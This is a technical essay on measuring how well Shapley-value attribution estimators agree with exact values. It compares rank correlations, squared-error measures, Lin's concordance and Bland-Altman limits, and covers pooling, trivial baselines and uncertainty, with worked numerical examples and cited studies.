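Six features form 15 pairs. The reversed tail puts three pairs in the wrong order, so its Kendall correlation is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.60. The swapped top puts one pair in the wrong order, which gives (14 − 1)/15 = 0.87. Kendall is easier to interpret than Spearman, since a value of 0.60 means that 80% of the pairs are in the right order. Otherwise the two measures overlap heavily, so reporting both adds little. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) repeated all its comparisons of training-data rankings with Spearman in place of Kendall, and the datasets with low scores on one also had low scores on the other.

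Rank correlations suit uses in which the whole order matters, including the bottom. For example, someone who wants to delete the least valuable training examples needs the lowest ranks to be right. For a loan officer who tells an applicant the main reasons for a refusal, a rank correlation gives far too much weight to features that contribute only a fraction of a point.

One remedy is to weight the ranking by position. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) does this with rank-biased overlap, which it uses beside Kendall's measure. For every depth *d*, rank-biased overlap takes the share of players common to the top *d* places of both lists, then averages these shares with weights that shrink as *d* grows. If each weight is half the one before, the swapped top scores 0.50, because its first place is wrong, and the reversed tail scores 0.98. The measure also works when the two lists don't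 contain the same items. Its weakness is that the researcher has to choose how fast the weights shrink. If each is 90% of the one before, the same two estimates score 0.90 and 0.97, which are hard to tell apart.

Precision at *k* drops everything except membership of the top group. If *K* is the set of the *k* players with the highest reference values and *K̂* the corresponding set for the estimate, it is

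$$P@k = \frac{|K\cap\hat K|}{k}$$

Top-*k* overlap ignores the order of features within the top *k*, the order of the remaining features and the sizes of all the attributions. An explanation that swaps the two highest-ranked features scores 0 at *k* = 1 and 1 at *k* = 2. The measure suits explanations that name a fixed number of features, provided *k* is the number users will see.

Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, distinguish this graded version from a binary one, which is 1 only if the whole set is right. Averaged over repeated runs, the binary version is the probability of getting the whole set right. Neither version measures how large a mistake is in Shapley value, so Kolpaczki et al. also use the inclusion-exclusion error of Kariyappa and colleagues. This is the smallest ε for which every selected player's true value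 is at most ε below the *k*-th highest true value, and every omitted player's is at most ε above it. For the reversed tail at *k* = 4, the estimate includes a feature worth 0.1 when the fourth-highest value is 0.3, so the error is 0.2 points. For the swapped top at *k* = 1, the error is 5 points.

Because attributions can be negative, every ranking measure requires a choice between sorting by value and sorting by absolute value. A feature that lowers a risk by 8 points can rank last by value but near the top by absolute value. Sorting by absolute value shows which features matter most, but an estimate of −10 then gets the same rank as the correct +10, so the signs need a separate check.

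### Mean squared error and what it contains

The mean squared error compares the numbers themselves:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i-\phi_i)^2$$

The square root of the mean squared error (RMSE) is in the same unit as the attributions. For the swapped top, it is 2.9 points of risk. Some papers, including *SIM-Shapley* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025), omit the division by *n*, so one published squared error can be six times as large as another for the same six-feature estimate.

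The number depends on the scale of the model's output, which makes it useless for comparing a model of risk in percent with a model of house prices in dollars. Stiller and colleagues therefore divide by the size of the reference:

$$\mathrm{NRMSE} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\phi_i)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i\phi_i^2}}$$

The normalised root mean squared error (RMSE) is 0.5 for the halved estimate and 1 for an estimate that gives every player zero. The shifted estimate scores 1.09, which is worse than giving every player zero, although it scores perfectly on three correlations. Other researchers use the same name for the RMSE divided by the range or the standard deviation of the reference, so papers need to state the formula with the number.

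Both error measures are useful when the amounts matter, such as when paying data owners in proportion to their Shapley values or telling an applicant that her debts added 10 points. But they barely change when small values are in the wrong order. The reversed tail has an NRMSE of 0.025, which most researchers would readily accept.

With variances that divide by *n*, and *s* for the standard deviation, the mean squared error splits exactly into three parts:

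$$\mathrm{MSE} = (\bar a-\bar\phi)^2 + (s_a-s_\phi)^2 + 2\,s_a s_\phi\,(1-r)$$

The first term measures error in the average level, the second measures error in spread, and the last measures error in pattern. Pearson's *r* appears only in the last term. For the swapped top, the entire error of 8.33 is in pattern. For the shifted estimate, the entire error of 25 is in level. The halved estimate's error of 5.26 consists of 1.91 for level and 3.34 for spread.

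*Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) uses a different split for randomised methods. It divides the error over many independent runs into squared bias, which remains when the runs are averaged, and variance, which differs from run to run. More samples reduce variance but would not correct a method that always returns half the right value. For methods that average *M* independent marginal contributions per player, Kolpaczki and colleagues show that the expected MSE is the average variance of a single contribution divided by *M*.

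Their analysis also explains how a method can do well on error and badly on finding the top players, or the reverse. Whether player *i* ranks above player *j* depends on the difference between their two estimates, and the variance of that difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(a_i - a_j) = \mathrm{Var}(a_i) + \mathrm{Var}(a_j) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a_i,a_j)$$

If the estimates for two players each have a variance of 4 and their errors are independent, the difference between the estimates has a variance of 8. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9 because the method tests both players with the same coalitions, the variance of the difference falls to 0.8. The expected MSE is the same in both cases. An error shared by all players shifts every estimate by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking.

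### When estimate and reference share a total

The efficiency property fixes the sum of the exact Shapley values. Estimates from KernelSHAP and from sampled complete orders have the same sum, but those from some other methods don't. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) point out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* that efficiency fails for occlusion, which removes one feature at a time from the full input, and for a method that multiplies each input by the model's gradient.

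If the estimate and the reference have the same total, they have the same mean, so the level term in the MSE is zero. This rules out a uniform shift, and also a pure rescaling unless the total is zero. Halving every value, for example, would give a total of 8.3 points instead of 16.6. Efficiency does not rule out errors in pattern, since the reversed tail and the swapped top both have the right total. It also does not rule out errors in spread, which Pearson correlation does not detect.

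A common repair for a wrong total can produce such an error. Stiller and colleagues train a neural network to output attributions in one step and then distribute whatever is missing from the total evenly over the input area, which on a regular grid means an equal amount for every player. Applied to the shifted estimate, this repair takes 5 points from each feature and recovers the reference exactly. Applied to the halved estimate, it hands out the missing 8.3 points in six portions of 1.38 and gives

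6.38, 3.88, 1.88, 1.53, 1.48, 1.43.

The total is now correct and all three correlations are 1, but the largest feature gets 3.6 points too little and the smallest gets 14 times its true value. The repair lowered the NRMSE from 0.50 to 0.40 by removing the level term from the MSE, but it left the spread term of 3.34 unchanged.

The method of Fan and colleagues has a built-in tendency towards the same error. They estimate Shapley values by repeated small regressions with a fixed total, and add a penalty on large squared values to stabilise the result. For a given total, the sum of squares is smallest when all shares are equal, so the penalty pulls the estimates towards equal shares. Because the sampling rule treats all players alike, with unlimited samples the penalty shrinks every player's distance from the mean by the same factor, and the Pearson correlation stays at exactly 1. Fan and colleagues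 report Pearson correlations with established estimators, between 0.95 and 0.997 for importance over a whole dataset, under the name "consistency". They also find the bias of their method negligible in practice. That may well be true for the small penalties they use, but a correlation can't establish it, because this kind of shrinkage doesn't lower the correlation.

### Ties, constant references and true values near zero

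In the three-player game, players 1 and 2 each have a Shapley value of 2, and player 3 has a value of 1. An estimate of 2.1, 1.9 and 1 is close, with a Pearson correlation of 0.985. For Spearman, the usual convention gives tied players the average of the places they occupy, so the reference ranks are 1.5, 1.5 and 3. The estimate's ranks are 1, 2 and 3, which gives a correlation of 0.87. This is the highest Spearman correlation possible for any estimate that separates the tied players, however slightly. Kendall's formula as given above counts the tied pair as neither right nor wrong and gives 2/3. A common variant, tau-b, adjusts the denominator for ties and gives 0.82.

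If software instead breaks ties by the order in which the features are listed, the estimate (2.1, 1.9, 1) gets a Spearman correlation of 1 and the equally good estimate (1.9, 2.1, 1) gets 0.5. Ties are common in real tests because the dummy-player axiom gives every irrelevant feature a value of zero. For precision at *k*, Kolpaczki and colleagues solve the problem by accepting any set of *k* players whose reference values have the highest possible sum. With *k* = 1 in the three-player game, either player 1 or player 2 counts as correct.

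Pearson, Spearman and tau-b are undefined when all reference values are equal, because their formulas then divide by zero. This happens in the earlier example of a game in which three players earn 1 together and smaller coalitions earn nothing, so that each player has a value of 1/3. The Pearson correlation with this reference is undefined for both the wrong estimate (1/2, 0, 1/2) and the correct answer. The NRMSE is still defined, and is 0.71 for the wrong estimate and 0 for the correct one. Floating-point arithmetic can hide this problem, because rounding can make the three reference values differ in the sixteenth decimal place, and the software then reports a correlation that reflects only rounding.

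Pearson correlation is also undefined when the estimates are constant. Stiller and colleagues tested integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline input to the actual one, on outputs that can only be 0 or 1. The slope of such an output is zero almost everywhere, so the method gave every player zero. They report a dash for its Pearson correlation and exactly 1 for its NRMSE. Silently dropping the undefined cases before averaging would remove some of the method's worst failures from its score.

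Relative error, |*aᵢ* − φ*ᵢ*|/|φ*ᵢ*|, divides each error by the true value to make attributions of different sizes comparable. This makes it unreliable when a true value is near zero and undefined for a dummy player. In the reversed tail, the feature worth 0.1 has an estimate of 0.3, so its relative error is 200% even though the absolute error is only 0.2. Averaged over the six features, the relative error is 44% for the reversed tail and 25% for the swapped top, so it rates the reversed tail as worse, the opposite of what most users would want. The NRMSE avoids this by dividing once, by the size of the whole reference. It becomes unstable only for inputs whose attributions are all tiny, such as an applicant with every feature close to average.

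Rankings are also sensitive to near-zero values, because a little noise in the reference can reorder them. *Dynamic Shapley Computation* therefore removes all entries with a reference value below 0.001 in magnitude before computing its correlations. With a cutoff of 0.5, the same rule would remove the last three of the six features and raise the Spearman correlation of the estimate with the reversed tail from 0.77 to 1. Removing these features is reasonable if nobody uses the tail. But the filter depends only on the reference values, so if an estimate gave 8 points to a feature worth nothing, the filter would remove the estimate's worst error before the correlation was computed.

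### Correlation and agreement

Medicine and chemistry have dealt with this problem for longer, because laboratories often want to replace an expensive measurement with a cheap one. Statisticians in those fields distinguish correlation, which means that two sets of readings rise and fall together, from agreement, which means that one reading can replace the other. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high correlates perfectly with a correct one. *From a glimpse into the key aspects of calibration and correlation*, a guide for analytical chemists, warns against using the two words as synonyms, because the correlation coefficient only indicates how close the points lie to the fitted line.

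A high correlation can also come from the choice of cases. *A Nondestructive Indirect Approach to Long-Term Wood Moisture Monitoring* cites the statisticians Bland and Altman, who observed that any two methods meant to measure the same thing will correlate well on samples that vary widely. Shapley values often vary widely within a single prediction. The reversed tail has a Pearson correlation of 0.9995 with the reference over all six features. The correlation falls to 0.92 without the two largest features and to −1 for the last three alone, although each feature's error stays the same.

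Lin's concordance correlation coefficient, from 1989, keeps the familiar scale of a correlation and adds penalties for level and spread:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2\,r\,s_a s_\phi}{s_a^2+s_\phi^2+(\bar a-\bar\phi)^2}$$

The concordance correlation coefficient measures how close the points lie to the 45-degree line on which estimate and reference are equal, whereas Pearson's *r* is 1 for points on any rising line. *Myocardial blood flow quantification by Rb-82 cardiac PET/CT*, which compares two programs for analysing heart scans, expresses concordance as the product of Pearson's *r* and a correction factor for bias, and reports both. For the halved estimate, *r* is 1 and the factor is 0.72, so the concordance is 0.72. The concordance is 0.52 for the shifted estimate and 0.80 for the repaired estimate, which has the right total but half the right spread. For the reversed tail and the swapped top,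 concordance equals Pearson's *r* because their means and spreads are right.

Concordance is still relative to how widely the values vary, so it does not replace an error in points. Pandit and Schuller (2019), in *The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient and the Mean Square Error*, worked out the relation between the two measures and found that neither determines the other. The reason is visible when one rewrites the coefficient with the covariance *c* = *r s_a s*_φ:

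$$\rho_c = \frac{2c}{\mathrm{MSE}+2c}$$

If two estimates have the same MSE, the one with the larger covariance with the exact values has the higher concordance. Halving the six values gives an MSE of 5.26 and a concordance of 0.72, while adding 2.29 to each gives the same MSE and a concordance of 0.84.

Bland and Altman's own method gives up the single coefficient. One computes the difference between the two readings for every case and reports

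$$\text{mean difference} \pm 1.96 \times \text{standard deviation of the differences}$$

as the limits of agreement. About 95% of differences should fall between them if the differences are normally distributed and neither their mean nor their spread changes over the range of measurement. To check these assumptions, one plots each difference against the average of its two readings. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, a systematic review, found the method in 85% of the agreement studies it covered. In an example from *TRIAGE*, a set of guidelines on evaluating medical AI, method A reads 27 units lower than method B on average, with limits at −95.5 and +41.2. The limits alone rule out swapping one for the other, and the plot adds that the gap widens at high readings.

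For the shifted estimate, every difference is 5 and both limits are 5, so the error is easy to see and correct. The swapped top has a mean difference of 0 and limits of ±6.2 points, compared with ±0.25 for the reversed tail. The halved estimate violates the assumptions behind the limits because its differences grow with the size of the attribution, which only the plot shows. Its limits of −5.3 and +2.5 suggest that the method sometimes overestimates, although all six values are too low. *Use of clinical tolerance limits for assessing agreement* lists this pattern, called proportional bias, among the conditions in which the standard limits are problematic. Estimates with the right total always have a mean difference of zero, so only the width of the limits and the slope of the plot are informative for them. A real analysis of this kind needs far more than six values, and collecting them means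 combining several predictions, which has its own difficulties.

The most useful practice in this literature may be deciding in advance how much disagreement is acceptable. *Measuring core temperature using the proprietary application and thermo-smartphone adapter* set its limit at ±0.5 °C before comparing a phone-based thermometer with an established one. The bank could similarly decide that an attribution may be wrong by at most 1 point of risk. When a validation study of an explanation method reports only a correlation, it has no comparable threshold, so whatever correlation the method achieved can be called "high".

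### Combining measures

Adding a second measure helps only if it detects errors that the first misses. *DUPRE* (2025), which predicts the worth of coalitions of data owners to avoid training a model for each coalition, used Pearson and Kendall correlation in a test with eight owners and exact Shapley values. Both measures give a perfect score to estimates that are all half the exact values, or that all differ from them by the same constant, so they can't show whether the owners would receive the right payments. A second test in the paper used Pearson with the mean squared error (MSE), which detects both kinds of error. Both measures improved steadily as the method evaluated more coalitions. When the error is mostly sampling noise, most measures improve together, so the choice between them matters less than it does for a method with a systematic error.

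Stiller and colleagues pair Pearson with the NRMSE because Pearson responds to shape and the NRMSE to magnitude. A Pearson correlation near 1 with a large NRMSE points to a wrong level or spread, which a simple recalibration might fix. If both scores are bad, the pattern itself is wrong. The pair still fails to detect the estimate with the reversed tail, which has a Pearson correlation of 0.9995 and an NRMSE of 0.025. Ancona and colleagues chose the RMSE and Spearman, which together detect all four wrong estimates. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* uses nearly the same pair and also splits the error into bias and variance.

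For most purposes an error measure should come first, because a perfect score on it guarantees that the estimate equals the reference. Lin's concordance guarantees this too, but unlike the RMSE it does not express the error in points of risk. The second measure depends on the use: precision at the number of features shown to the user, Spearman if the full order matters, or Pearson if people will look at a rescaled heat map. A low Spearman correlation with good precision at five usually means that the small values are out of order, and *PolySHAP* (2026) gives this explanation for such a result in its largest games. Researchers who prefer to report Pearson can add the means and standard deviations of both lists, so that readers can compute the mean squared error from the three-part formula and see how much of it comes from level, spread or pattern.

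## Pooling, small numbers of players and baselines

A validation study usually covers many inputs, so its estimates and reference values form two tables, each with a row for each input and a column for each player. The correlation between the tables depends on which cells are compared. Suppose the reference values are (1, 2, 3) for one input and (11, 12, 13) for another, and a method estimates (3, 2, 1) and (13, 12, 11), reversing the order of the players both times. The Pearson correlation is −1 within each input, 0.95 when all six pairs of values are pooled, and 1 for each player across the two inputs.

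| What the correlation runs across | What a high value means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Players within each input | The method shows which players matter most for this input | −1 |
| Inputs, for one player at a time | The method shows for which inputs this player matters most | 1 |
| Players, after averaging over inputs | The method shows which players matter most overall | −1 |
| All six pairs of values at once | A mixture of the above | 0.95 |

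The 0.95 comes almost entirely from the difference between the two inputs. The input means are 2 and 12, each 5 away from the overall mean of 7, which adds 6 × 5² = 150 to the sum of products and to both sums of squares. The differences within the inputs add 4 to each sum of squares and −4 to the sum of products. The pooled correlation is therefore

$$r = \frac{150-4}{150+4} = 0.95$$

Many estimators can get the between-input sum of squares, 150, from two evaluations of the value function per input. By efficiency, these give the total to be shared, and dividing it by the number of players gives the input's mean Shapley value. Splitting each total equally, as (2, 2, 2) and (12, 12, 12), gives a pooled correlation of 0.99 without estimating anything about any individual player.

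Inputs can also differ in how widely their attributions vary. *Explaining Identity-aware Graph Classifiers through the Language of Motifs* (Perotti, Bajardi and colleagues, 2022) explains a classifier that diagnoses autism from brain networks. The players are motifs, small connected patterns of links between brain regions. The largest score is about 0.02 for one patient and 0.0004 for another. If a researcher pooled these two patients, the second patient's explanation would contribute roughly 1/2,500 as much as the first's to the sums of squares, so reversing it would hardly change the correlation.

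Pooling can also make a method look worse. If the exact Shapley values are (1, 2, 3) for both inputs and the estimates are (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30), the correlation within each input is 1 but the pooled correlation is 0.42. Whether the lower score is appropriate depends on how the explanations will be used. A loan officer explaining one refusal needs the relative sizes of the attributions within that input, but an auditor looking for the applicants most hurt by their postcode has to compare one feature across applicants, and a tenfold change of scale would mislead them.

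Researchers who evaluate automatic scores for machine-written text face the same choice, with text-generating systems in place of players. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) notes that the translation score BLEU has a correlation with human judgement above 0.9 across systems' averages but below 0.5 across single segments of text. *Ties Matter* (2023) reports that the main annual comparison of translation scores used to compute correlations within each source segment, then pooled everything in 2021 and used three groupings in 2022. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) ranked 32 scores by twelve combinations of grouping and correlation coefficient. No two combinations gave exactly the same ranking, and changing the grouping made more difference than changing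 the coefficient. They also complain that some studies don't clearly describe their grouping.

Gao and colleagues nevertheless found that pooled Pearson correlation performed best in their tests. It separated pairs of scores most sharply, and when they split the inputs in half 1,000 times, it gave the most similar rankings in the two halves. But a measure can also be stable because it rewards something stable and irrelevant. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes "sentinel" scores, designed to expose such flaws. One is based only on the source text, so it gives every translation of a segment the same score. It can't rank those translations, but it can do well in a pooled correlation if some texts are harder to translate than others. The equal split can serve as the same kind of check for Shapley values. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) argues that the level of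 a measure should depend on its meaning and intended use, which seems right here too.

### Values tracked over training

Researchers who train a team of agents can also pool evaluations from different points in training. Suppose agent A's exact Shapley value rises steadily from 0 to 6 and agent B's from 0 to 3. If a method swaps the two agents' values, each agent's estimates still have a correlation of 1 with its exact values over time, even though the method ranks the agents wrongly at every evaluation after the start. Splitting the team reward equally, so that both estimates rise to 4.5, also gives each agent a correlation of 1.

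A shared trend can produce a high correlation even when the values are noisy. If an estimate and a reference both rise steadily by 10 over training, with unrelated fluctuations that have a standard deviation of 1, the rise has a variance of 10²/12 = 8.3 and the fluctuations have a variance of 1. The expected correlation is therefore about 8.3/(8.3 + 1) = 0.89.

This is a concern for *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, which evaluates its teams at 201 points during training. Its heat maps show coefficients for each agent separately, which suggests that each coefficient is computed across a series of evaluations. In two of its environments, each agent's importance is highly correlated with the team's total reward because the agents have similar abilities. An equal split of the reward might therefore be a strong baseline there.

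Correlating across the agents at each evaluation avoids the trend, and gives −1 for the method that confuses A and B. If there are too few agents for that, one can correlate the changes from one evaluation to the next, which lowers the expected correlation from 0.89 to 0 in the example with noise. But differencing amplifies noise, so it can also hide real agreement. Neighbouring evaluations also usually resemble each other, in which case 201 of them contain less information than 201 independent ones. If neighbouring values in both series have a correlation of 0.9, a standard correction reduces 201 evaluations to the equivalent of about 21 independent ones.

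### What a few players can show

With two players, the correlation within one input is always 1 or −1 when it is defined, because a straight line passes through any two points. An average of 0.9 over many such inputs means only that the method put the players in the right order 95% of the time, regardless of the sizes of the attributions.

With three untied players, the Spearman correlation has four possible values. A random ranking gives 1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, and 0.5 or −0.5 with probability 1/3 each. Swapping two neighbours in the correct ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, however close their true values are. The Pearson correlation can take any value between −1 and 1, but with so few players it is often high by chance. The last column below assumes random estimates from a normal distribution.

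| Players | Chance of a perfect random ranking | Chance of a Pearson correlation above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 in 6 | 14% |
| 4 | 1 in 24 | 5% |
| 5 | 1 in 120 | 1.9% |
| 8 | 1 in 40,320 | 0.1% |

*Evaluating the IWSLT2023 Speech Translation Tasks* (2024) has this difficulty, with between 2 and 20 translation systems per comparison, and acknowledges that the smallest comparisons sometimes had too few for statistical significance. It reports both Pearson and Spearman correlations to make the analysis more robust, but this can't help when there are only two systems, because the two coefficients are then always identical.

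Averaging over more inputs makes a high correlation by chance less likely. For random rankings of three players, the average Spearman correlation has a standard deviation of 0.71 with one input and 0.07 with 100. This assumes that the method guesses separately for each input. If one player nearly always comes first and another nearly always last, a method can guess that order once, repeat it, and be right on nearly all 100 inputs.

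### What a trivial answer scores

Suppose the exact Shapley values are (10, 5, 1) for one applicant and (9, 6, 1) for another. Giving both applicants the same average explanation, (9.5, 5.5, 1), produces a correlation above 0.99 with each applicant's exact values. Swapping the two applicants' explanations still produces a correlation of 0.98. A new method that scores 0.98 on these data therefore does worse than the constant explanation, but readers can't tell unless the researcher reports both scores.

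The constant answer here is the average attribution, the first baseline to try when the same players appear in every input. The average should come from other inputs than those in the test, since with few inputs each one noticeably shifts the average towards itself. One can also subtract the average from both the reference and the estimate before correlating them. The exact values become (0.5, −0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0), and the swapped explanations drop from 0.98 to −1. A related measure compares errors:

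$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{method}}}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Skill is 1 for a perfect method and 0 for one with the same squared error as the baseline. The swapped explanations have four times the baseline's squared error, so their skill is −3.

How well an average attribution performs depends on the data. Perotti and colleagues rank motifs by their average absolute score over all the brain networks, and one motif has a negligible average but matters a great deal for one patient. An average attribution would miss it in that patient's explanation.

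Leave-one-out is a useful second baseline. It removes each player once from the full coalition, which takes *n* + 1 evaluations for *n* players. It gives exact Shapley values for linear models with independent replacement, but in the three-player game its correlation with the exact values is −1. If leave-one-out does nearly as well as the new method, the test cases contain few interactions that could expose an error. Agent Importance is a leave-one-out score, so it needs other baselines, such as the equal split of the team reward.

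A simple estimator can be hard to beat. The simplest approximation that Perotti and colleagues tested uses only two marginal contributions per motif, one with no other motif in the coalition and one with all the others. In the three-player game, the average of these two contributions gives the exact values, because the players interact only in pairs. On simulated graphs with eight motifs, correlations with the exact scores were above 0.95, even when the researchers made some motifs occur together. On the brain networks, with ten motifs, the median correlation was 0.997. Perotti and colleagues took this as justification for using the approximation to explain the same data with 100 motifs, where no exact scores exist. But these brain networks are nearly useless for testing a more elaborate estimator, which could raise the median correlation by at most 0.003.

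The comparison is fair only if both methods have the same computational budget. Ancona and colleagues measure the budget in evaluations of the network, because running time also depends on how well the code is written. Their method passes a mean and a variance through each layer, which takes about twice the usual number of operations, so they count each of its evaluations double. By the same logic, an estimator that uses 2*n* evaluations should be compared with sampling about two orders. For methods that train a network to produce explanations, the budget should include the training, spread over the number of explanations the user expects to need.

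### Averages and their uncertainty

With many inputs, the distribution of the per-input correlations is more informative than their average. Perotti and colleagues plot this distribution as box plots over 500 test graphs and report quartiles of 0.994 and 0.999 for the brain networks. These quartiles show that the method rarely fails on such data, which the median of 0.997 alone would not establish.

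Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, report the mean and standard deviation of the correlation over all test cases. They train networks that estimate the Shapley values and then add them up to make the prediction. Their reference values come from long KernelSHAP runs. On the five-feature Pollen dataset, one network has a mean Spearman correlation of 0.285 with a standard deviation of 0.442. Random rankings of five features would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so many of the network's rankings are little better than guesses.

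The standard deviation is easy to confuse with the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the mean. *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning* (2022) gives standard errors beside its average Spearman correlations. Pollen has a standard deviation of 0.442 over 770 test cases, so its standard error is 0.442/√770 = 0.016. A paper could report the same result as 0.285 ± 0.442 or as 0.285 ± 0.016. The standard error is the right one for comparing methods, but a user with a single explanation needs the standard deviation.

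Means also describe skewed distributions poorly. On another of the datasets, Alkhatib and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.942 ± 0.092, a range that extends above the maximum of 1. They also report the coefficient of determination, which is 1 for a perfect estimate and has no lower limit. For FastSHAP, which trains a network to output Shapley values directly, this coefficient has a mean of −0.024 and a standard deviation of 9.96 on one dataset. At least a few explanations must have had very large errors, and the median would show how the method does on a typical case.

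Statisticians often average correlations after applying Fisher's transformation,

$$z = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which stretches the scale near 1 and −1. If *r* comes from *n* independent pairs of normally distributed values, *z* is roughly normal with a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3). For eight players, an observed correlation of 0.9 would get a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.98.

The assumptions fit explanations poorly. Players' estimates are not independent, since they often share sampled coalitions and a fixed total. The standard error is infinite for three players, and *z* is infinite whenever *r* is 1, which always happens with two players in the right order. A single correlation of 1 would then raise the average over all inputs to 1. Even without infinite values, the transformation gives high correlations more weight. Correlations of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.3 have a plain mean of 0.73,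 but a mean of 0.90 after transforming, averaging and transforming back. The higher mean makes sense if the three are noisy measurements of one underlying correlation, but it hides the bad explanation if they come from explanations of different quality.

Treating players as a sample has a deeper problem. The six features in the bank's model are all the features it has, so their correlation has no sampling error from the choice of players. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data with replacement. Applied to players, it might include debts twice and leave out income, and that set of players doesn't correspond to any game of interest.

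The choice of inputs varies, and often the training run does too. A sound bootstrap therefore draws whole inputs with replacement, keeping all the players of each one together. It computes the average or pooled correlation for the new sample, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Treating the players as independent instead can make the interval much too narrow. With 50 inputs, 20 features and a pooled correlation of 0.9, Fisher's formula applied to 1,000 supposedly independent pairs gives an interval from 0.89 to 0.91. If the features of one input contributed no more information than a single pair, the interval would be 0.83 to 0.94.

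A claim about newly trained models or teams requires resampling whole runs, because even thousands of inputs from one run don't show how much runs differ. The Agent Importance experiments used ten runs, which permit only a rough interval. A comparison of two estimators should use the same inputs for both. One can then resample the differences between their scores, which largely cancels out the difficulty of the inputs. For claims about datasets in general, the datasets are the sample. Alkhatib and colleagues treat them this way when they compare their networks using rank-based tests over 25 datasets.

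### Whether a "high" correlation has a threshold

No accepted threshold for a good correlation seems to exist. Perotti and colleagues call correlations above 0.95 a very good approximation, but they don't base this on how the explanations would be used or on how a trivial answer would score. Rules of thumb from other fields are no substitute. Much of psychology counts a correlation of 0.5 as large, but researchers there are relating different traits, whereas an estimate is supposed to equal its reference value.

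One can derive a threshold from a tolerable error. If the estimates have the right mean and spread, the formula for the mean squared error in the previous section becomes

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = s_\phi\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

where *s*_φ is the standard deviation of the reference values. The six attributions of the bank's applicant have a standard deviation of 3.7 points, so a typical error of at most 1 point of risk requires a correlation of at least 0.96. For an applicant whose attributions vary half as much, 0.85 is enough. The same tolerance therefore leads to different thresholds for two customers of the same bank.

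For rankings, the share of pairs in the right order is a more natural basis for a threshold. If estimates and reference values are jointly normal, a Pearson correlation of 0.95 puts about 90% of pairs in the right order, and one of 0.9 about 86%. Whether one wrong pair in ten is acceptable depends on what the user does with the ranking. A method should also score higher than the best trivial answer. For the two applicants with nearly identical explanations, the constant answer has a correlation above 0.99, which would satisfy almost any rule of thumb.

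## Tests of feature-attribution estimators

In 2019, Ancona and colleagues scored their method, DASP, by root mean squared error and Spearman correlation. In 2022, Perotti and colleagues tested the least compute-intensive approximation for their method, GraphSHAP, and found correlations above 0.95 with exact scores on simulated graphs. Tests from 2025 and 2026 go up to a thousand players, where exact references are much harder to get.

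### Agreement with another estimator

The networks of Alkhatib and colleagues, called ViaSHAP, predict by summing one attribution *aᵢ* per feature. To turn these attributions into Shapley values, the researchers hide a random set of features during training and add a penalty to the usual prediction loss:

$$\Bigl[f(x_S) - f(\mathbf{0}) - \sum_{i\in S} a_i\Bigr]^2$$

Here *f* is the network's prediction, *x_S* is the input with only the features in *S* visible, and **0** is a baseline input with every feature hidden. The penalty is small if the visible features' attributions add up to the change those features cause in the prediction.

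A network can lower this penalty either by improving its attributions or by reducing the interactions between its features, because a purely additive model can bring the penalty to zero. Alkhatib and colleagues found that the attributions became more accurate as they gave the penalty more weight, with no loss of predictive performance until the weight was extreme. Part of that gain in accuracy may come from the models becoming easier to explain. ViaSHAP's values were also significantly closer to the reference than those of FastSHAP, the separately trained explainer. Easier models can't account for this difference, because both methods explained the same network.

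The main test compares four versions of the network with long KernelSHAP runs on 25 tabular datasets. Two are Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which learn a curve for each connection where an ordinary network learns a single weight. The other two are ordinary networks, one small and one with as many parameters as the first KAN. On the Adult census data, the average cosine similarity was 0.93 for the first KAN, 0.99 for the second, 0.57 for the small ordinary network and 0.95 for the large one. On the Indian Pines dataset, the first KAN scored 0.80 and the other three scored between 0.24 and 0.33, but on the MC1 dataset the first KAN scored lowest, at 0.47.

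The ranking of the four versions depends on the measure. The large ordinary network has the best average rank over the 25 datasets by cosine similarity, but the differences between the versions are not statistically significant. The first KAN ranks best by Spearman correlation, and the small ordinary network is significantly worse than the other three. Each version is also the model it explains, so each is scored against a different set of reference values. A version can score well because it has learned a simple function, even if that function predicts poorly.

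Fan and colleagues developed SIM-Shapley mainly for speed. It fits a small regression to each new batch of coalitions and blends the result into a running average. It stops when the largest standard error falls below a small fraction of the range of the estimates, such as 2.5%. A second version, Stable-SIM-Shapley, also discards unusually noisy batches and corrects for starting the running average at zero.

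The tests of SIM-Shapley and its stable version used data on bike rentals, German credit records, a Portuguese bank's marketing and New York Airbnb listings, with boosted trees for the first three and a neural network for the last. The comparison method for feature importance over a whole dataset was SAGE, an established sampling estimator. On the bank data, SAGE took 171 seconds, SIM-Shapley 46 and the stable version 37, and both versions had a Pearson correlation with SAGE of about 0.95. For single predictions, the new method's correlation with KernelSHAP ranged from 0.91 on the Airbnb data to 0.98 on the credit data, and it was between 1.5 and 7 times as fast.

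SAGE and KernelSHAP are also estimators, and Fan and colleagues stopped all the methods at the same convergence threshold. The correlations therefore compare estimates from ordinary runs, and noise in either estimate could explain why they fall 0.05 short of 1.

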